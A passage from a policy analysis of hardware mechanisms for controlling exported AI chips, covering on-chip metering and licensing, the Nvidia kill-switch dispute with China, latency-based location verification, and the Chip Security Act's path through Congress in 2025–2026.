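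Changes in training methods could undermine limits on networking between chips. One proposal that Ansari discusses would limit communication outside the approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. But start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link running at 1 gigabyte a second could carry about 2,280 gigabytes, over 100 times the size of a 10-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes a parameter. Leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can scale to them. Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades of feasibility, and found no published analysis of what limit would stop leading training runs while sparing legitimate scientific computing.

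Metering would record what a chip does, including the number of arithmetic operations, the power it uses and the data it moves to memory. A company could use tamper-resistant meters to prove that a training run had stayed below a legal threshold. Nvidia's GPUs already count operations, so metering should slow them only slightly. However, Nvidia built those counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement against a hostile owner.

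A meter also allows a license that the chip uses up as it works. A license for 90 days of full-speed computing would last 180 days on a chip running at half speed. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. The paper calls this offline licensing, a term that also covers licenses with an expiry date. In a version from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. A metered license limits the total work a smuggler can get from a chip, however long they keep it.

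### Easier exports as a reward

Chip designers have little commercial reason to develop any of this. In their January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested using access to markets as an incentive. Under their proposed "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise better treatment for chips with specified security features. For example, it could promise to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries. The companies would then pay for the research out of the sales they expected to gain.

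The December 2024 paper makes the offer more specific by proposing a presumption of approval for sales of chips with secure location verification to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, and a presumption of denial for chips without it. Burga later developed the idea in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which says BIS could reduce the number of chips a single firm may receive each year under an existing license exception. This would give designers a reason to develop more secure versions that avoid the tougher restrictions.

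The reward could disappear before a company finishes the work. The 2024 proposal is modeled on the advance market commitment, in which a government signs a binding contract to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. But BIS can rewrite its rules quickly, and it changed its policy on the H20 alone twice in 2025. A company starting a four-year hardware project could not rely on a promise about the rules in year five. The 2026 rules also use different criteria, based on chip performance and the buyer's country and ownership.

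Andreas Schumacher's *Trusted Chips*, published by CSIS, raises a broader doubt about cost and feasibility. It argues that officials use the phrase "trusted chips" for several goals that sometimes conflict. On-chip security is possible in principle for microcontrollers, processors and some memory chips, which make up 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market, but not for much of the rest, such as sensors and power components. This is a good argument against a general mandate, but a weaker one against the CNAS proposals, which concern processors that can sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

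Schumacher also asks policymakers to decide what level of certainty would count as success, and suggests that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95 percent compliance. That could be too low for AI chips, because five percent of the roughly one million controlled chips abroad in 2023 would be 50,000, enough to train a leading model of the time.

### The dispute over back doors

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). It claimed that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking functions in exported chips.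 A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*), but this one threatened Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia denied the charge and, within a week, published a broader argument against building such controls into chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that Nvidia's chips do not have such functions and should not have them, and that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

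Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because of the government access. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had cited it eight months earlier as a design to avoid. They wanted mechanisms that would not give officials access to private data. In the December 2024 CNAS paper, they say that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and they do not advocate such a capability.

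The reply is convincing on secrecy, because buyers would know about an operating license and it would not let anyone read their data. It is weaker on control, because whoever issues the keys for a 90-day license can shut down a data center within 90 days by refusing to renew. The mandatory updates may worry a foreign government even more, since the owner has to install whatever firmware the manufacturer signs. Aarne, Fist and Withers present it as an advantage that the US government could have the mechanisms installed now and decide later how to use them, but a foreign buyer would be accepting rules that had not been written yet.

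Licensing would also create the kind of single points of failure Nvidia described. An attacker who stole the signing keys could license smuggled chips, and one who took the licensing service offline for long enough could stop legitimate chips around the world. The December 2024 paper suggests requiring several companies and governments to approve each license. This would make abuse and theft harder, but it would also let more parties delay a renewal.

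The Chip Security Act is a bill introduced in May 2025 to detect smuggled chips. Its supporters say in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* that it explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. But the bill also calls for a study of further measures, which could become mandatory within two years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists "functionality throttling" among them, and a licensing system that slows down unlicensed chips could qualify.

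China's reaction also weakens the proposed incentive. Beijing summoned Nvidia over a function that the company says does not exist. Beijing would probably object more strongly to a real one, and a promise of easier exports to China would then be worth little to Nvidia.

### Later designs

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make the license harder to defeat. The engineer James Petrie first proposed a firmware version, which would be the quickest to deploy, but an attacker might need to defeat only one component. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for authorization and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than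 40,000 transistors once it has its own defenses against physical attack.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) make the other main proposal in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They seal the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. All data going in or out passes through this processor, so it can enforce many different rules and produce evidence of what the chip has done. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secret keys and can disable the chip permanently. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

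This design is meant mainly for agreements between countries. Onni Aarne, who also co-wrote the January 2024 CNAS report, and Petrie write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that it has its most distinctive advantages in such agreements. A license could require the approval of all or most of a group of governments, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. Ansari says nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

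Each government would also have to trust that the chips did only what the designers said. Ansari considers state sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat than state attacks on finished chips, because it can affect a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available ways to detect or prevent such sabotage and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection.

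## Location verification and the debate in Washington

Location verification requires less of a chip than an operating license does, because the chip only has to prove roughly where it is and keeps running whatever the result. In the December 2024 CNAS paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri cited country-level location verification as their example of an "implementable immediately" mechanism, and recommended more research before anyone relied on hardware for higher-stakes purposes. Of CNAS's hardware proposals, location verification has come closest to becoming law.

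### Measuring distance by delay

A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The signal has to go out and come back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

d = 300 × t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. In practice the chip will be even closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some time to compute its answer.

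A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case went to a company in eastern China. If they had ended up in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, a reply would have taken at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 38 milliseconds through a perfectly straight fiber.

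A congested network, an indirect cable route or a deliberate pause can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but nothing can make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, though a slow one doesn't show that it was smuggled.

The method works best far from the Chinese border. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China. Verification is harder in Vietnam, one of the countries to which the December 2024 paper suggested easier exports, because Hanoi is less than 150 km from China. A server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

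### What the method depends on and what it misses

The server also has to verify that the right chip answered, so each chip needs its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. The server sends a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A smuggler could use a computer in Singapore to relay the messages to a chip in Shanghai, but the reply would still have to travel the whole distance. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a congressional plan for such "cryptographic challenges", which would use technology already in the chips.

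This would defeat the trick in the dummy-server indictment, because a key can't be moved with a hair dryer the way a serial number sticker can. It would also make sampling unnecessary, since a server could check every chip every day and detect if even 100 out of a million had stopped responding quickly.

Besides those 100, tens of thousands of chips would go silent each year because they had broken. Others would be silent because they were in storage or in data centers that their owners deliberately keep off outside networks. Officials would mainly use location verification to decide where to look, and would still have to ask for the broken chips or visit the silent ones.

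Location verification works only if the chip's key stays secret. If a smuggler extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can reply in place of a chip in Shanghai, and a fast reply no longer shows where the chip is. Opening the hardware would give an attacker one chip's key at a time, but a firmware flaw could expose all of them. The servers also need protection, because if someone secretly moved one to Shenzhen, smuggled chips nearby would pass the check.

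A chip can also pass every location check while a Chinese company uses it. A firm in Beijing that rents GPUs in a Malaysian data center does not move them, so they stay where the exporter said they would be. BIS addressed this with its remote-access rule of November 2026, which depends on exporters knowing who a data center's customers are. A chip that fails the check keeps working in China unless it also needs an operating license.

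### From a request for ideas to a bill

In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and said that chips with such features could become exempt from some of the controls. These features would be closer to CNAS's bandwidth bottlenecking than to location verification, which does not affect what a chip can do.

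CNAS researchers responded to the interim final rule (IFR) in February 2024 in *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR*. The comments focus on the need for an explicit strategy, the enforcement of the chip controls and the definition of a data-center chip, rather than hardware mechanisms. For enforcement, the researchers recommended the chip registry and random inspections from the 2023 paper, and new groups of countries based on the risk of diversion.

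The comments also warn about the limits of enforcement. BIS wanted to keep China from both general-purpose and specialized models, but the leading specialized models, for tasks such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips, far fewer than general-purpose ones. Denying a Chinese laboratory a few dozen chips would be very difficult, and developers could train some specialized models on gaming GPUs anyway. Location verification has the same limitation, since a smuggler who needs 50 chips can report 50 as broken.

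Congress also began to take an interest in the subject in 2024, when a Senate appropriations report addressed it. The December CNAS paper says lawmakers had expressed interest in giving chip companies incentives to develop secure mechanisms.

The most active legislator on the issue has been Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before entering Congress. In 2025 he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would have BIS track chips after export and would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

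Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported on May 15 that eight House members from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill required location verification but left out the second part of Foster's plan. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it did not require chipmakers to do anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has confirmed that this work is under way.

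### How the bill changed

The May 2025 text of the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and requires a "chip security mechanism" instead. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, this can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits or inventories. Companies' attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department chooses among these options, so it could carry out the law without requiring any chip to respond to a server.

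Some flexibility is reasonable. A data center with no outside connection cannot take part in location verification, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the option of audits protects such sites. Flexibility also lets Congress avoid choosing a technology that may soon be out of date.

But the alternatives are much weaker against a smuggler. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them, as the defendants in the dummy-server case allegedly did. An attestation is weaker still, because a shell company set up to deceive Nvidia would readily sign one. The committee's text does require the mechanism to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. That gives the department a basis for insisting on something better, but the requirement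 applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The later deadline would also give smugglers six more months. If they continued at the rate of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024, another 70,000 chips would reach China in that time. Rehman notes that the deadline is a maximum, so the department could act sooner.

Other provisions address the worry about back doors. CSIS found that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The Commerce Department would also have to make sure that the required mechanisms did not introduce security vulnerabilities.

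### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group that represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's views in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarized. He said that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions, and he recalled them saying of the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in the answer, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

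Nvidia's own actions support him, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes already exist on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use it if they are outside the United States. These companies will be able to use the records to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

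That announcement makes it hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show whether tracking works against smugglers. The trade associations say that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide while its opponents are blocking its use. Both have a point. Customers chose to install the tool, so it hasn't been tested against owners who want to hide where their chips are, and 100,000 chips is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. But the bill's supporters only need a system that works better than paper records and announced visits, and a gradual rollout would expose many of its faults.

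Nvidia's requirement also has gaps. It covers an important type of business, cloud companies outside the United States such as Megaspeed, but not distributors, universities or a shell company that claims to be buying for its own use. Nvidia also enforces the rule itself, although it would lose sales by doing so. Voltgrid News noted that the company had given no start date.

The announcement came a day before Congress began several days of questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg described the new policy as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and said it supported writing them into law.

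### The defense bill

The Chip Security Act has its best chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control bills to the 2027 version. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

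Opponents wanted to keep the chip bills out of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had already lobbied successfully to remove a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

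This time the lobbying has been less successful. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for them. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final package or voted on it.

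Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the alternatives to location verification remain in the bill after the negotiations. If the one-year deadline also remains and the bill becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

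Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. The requirement would revive the part of his plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and it resembles the operating license in *Secure, Governable Chips*.

### CNAS's part in the debate

CNAS's proposals often resemble Washington's decisions, but there is little direct evidence that one led to the other. The order of events rules out some connections. BIS requested hardware proposals in October 2023, almost three months before *Secure, Governable Chips* appeared, and the Chip Security Act came about a month before the 2025 smuggling paper.

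The December 2024 paper is a more plausible influence on the bill, because it came out five months earlier and describes the same kind of location check. TechSpot's article on Foster's plan, *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, cites Fist, the paper's lead author, for the claim that timing a chip's replies would show which country it was in. The citation shows that journalists treated a CNAS author as an authority on the method, but not that Foster got the idea from CNAS. Foster knew enough about chips to have thought of it independently, and engineers had long used network delays to estimate distances.

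CNAS researchers put their enforcement proposals to BIS in their February 2024 comments. The bureau has since singled out five countries for a license requirement because of the risk of diversion, an approach similar to the country groups in the comments. But that rule came almost three years later, after several prosecutions and much press coverage, any of which could have prompted it. Neither of the 2026 chip rules sets up a chip registry or random inspections.

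The proposals that don't involve hardware have had mixed results. Grunewald and Fist wanted exporters to notify BIS of chip exports. The November 2026 rule effectively does this for the five countries, since BIS now learns of each sale there through a license application or a report. They also supported rewards for whistleblowers, who could be valuable because smuggling involves many brokers, warehouse workers and freight companies. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill for such rewards, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025, but it is not one of the three bills that Scott agreed to attach.

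BIS has received part of the funding that Fist and Grunewald wanted for it. In 2023 they asked for about $57 million more a year, and in 2025 they backed a total budget of $313 million. Congress kept the bureau at $191 million through fiscal year 2025, then gave it about $235 million for 2026. The $44 million increase is about three-quarters of what they requested in 2023, and it came after smuggling had probably passed the tens of thousands of chips a year that their 2023 paper warned of.
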